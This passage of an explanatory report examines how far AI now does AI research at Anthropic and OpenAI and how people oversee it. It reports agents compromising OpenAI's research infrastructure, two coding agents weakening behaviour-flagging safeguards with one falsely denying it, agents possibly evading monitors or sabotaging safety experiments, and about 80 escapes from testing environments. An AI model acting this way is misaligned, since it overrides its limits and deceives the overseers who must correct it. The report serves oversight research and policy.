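Anthropic has tried to measure the same shift across its own research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

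In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, so a director's ten-minute decision to cancel a project would count for very little. OpenAI's count of planning text has the same weakness. Claude also rated its own role, and those ratings could be too high or too low.

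To check how much this matters, METR staff used unusual access to Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Globaia's summary of the assessment adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on its own.

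### Who decides to scale, pause or release

OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems, and it paused some of its work in July and August 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its safety policy, and then required researchers to run the model only in higher-security environments.

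These decisions delayed valuable work, which makes them better evidence of human control than a written policy. But they affected OpenAI's training as a whole less than they affected Astra. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra for the kinds of training OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. It follows that the other models had been allocated nearly three times as much as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how laboratories use the computing power that new restrictions free up.

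The July pause began only after agents had compromised the infrastructure, so people could limit what happened next but not prevent the incident. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its rivals. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

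### When agents prepare the evidence

People need evidence to decide whether to continue a training run or release a model, and agents are gathering more and more of it. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could refuse, but unless they checked the pipeline independently, nearly everything they knew about the fault came from Claude.

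One view is that people keep most of their leverage in this position. Releases are far rarer than permission prompts, so managers can spend days on each one, ask another team to repeat an experiment, or refuse if they are not satisfied, without having to prove a problem. Agents can also run safety tests that staff never had time for. If agents make better predictions about what a model will do, people's judgement about which risks are acceptable may become more valuable, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would expect.

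The opposing view is that a decision can be no better than the evidence behind it. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious problem, and a manager stops every model whose problem is revealed in an agent's report. The manager stops eight of the ten if the reports reveal 80% of the problems, but only four if they reveal 40%, even though the manager's authority and judgement are the same in both cases.

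Agents might also distort the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of a March 2026 paper, warns that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models. In a milder case, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied it. This differs from falsifying a safety test, but managers rely on such safeguards to learn when something is wrong.

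Speed adds to the difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people used one of two Claude models to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. If results arrive nearly twice as fast and the same number of people judge them, each result gets little more than half as much attention.

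Checking work in time can be hard even when it has definite answers. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument. Checking whether a model is safe to release is much harder than checking a proof.

Evidence that people prepare has weaknesses too. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk. After Anthropic's next report, in August, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both cases, outsiders questioned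 the evidence. The case for continued human leverage is therefore strongest where decision-makers have information that neither the agents nor the team that wants the release has prepared.

### Measuring oversight

The March 2026 paper proposes that companies track the effects of automated research as well as how much of it AI does. Its measures include how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included oversight of agents among its three measures, alongside AI-led research and the allocation of computing power. Together with OpenAI's figures, its results give some early indicators:

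| Indicator | Reported figure | What could hide behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without intervention | 46% of 2–4-hour tasks at OpenAI, October | Tasks where someone should have intervened |
| Agents' actions blocked before they happen | About 1 in 47,000 at Anthropic, August | Harmful actions that the monitor allowed |
| Flagged transcripts that go to a person | About 50 of 100,000 a week at Anthropic | Serious problems that the software ranked too low |

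A rise in the first figure could mean better agents or less attentive researchers. The number of blocked actions would fall if agents behaved better, but also if they learned to avoid the monitor.

The third figure is the most useful for understanding what people do. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and people receive the 50 or so it ranks highest, or one in 2,000. Fifty is few enough to read properly, so these reviewers may have far more time per case than Cigna's doctors did. But whoever sets the ranking affects all 100,000 transcripts, and the reviewers' influence depends on that ranking, as a radiologist's does when AI decides which scans nobody reads.

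Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR had access to Anthropic but could publish only part of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI wants the law to make laboratories publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments,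 and asked for an order requiring safeguards.
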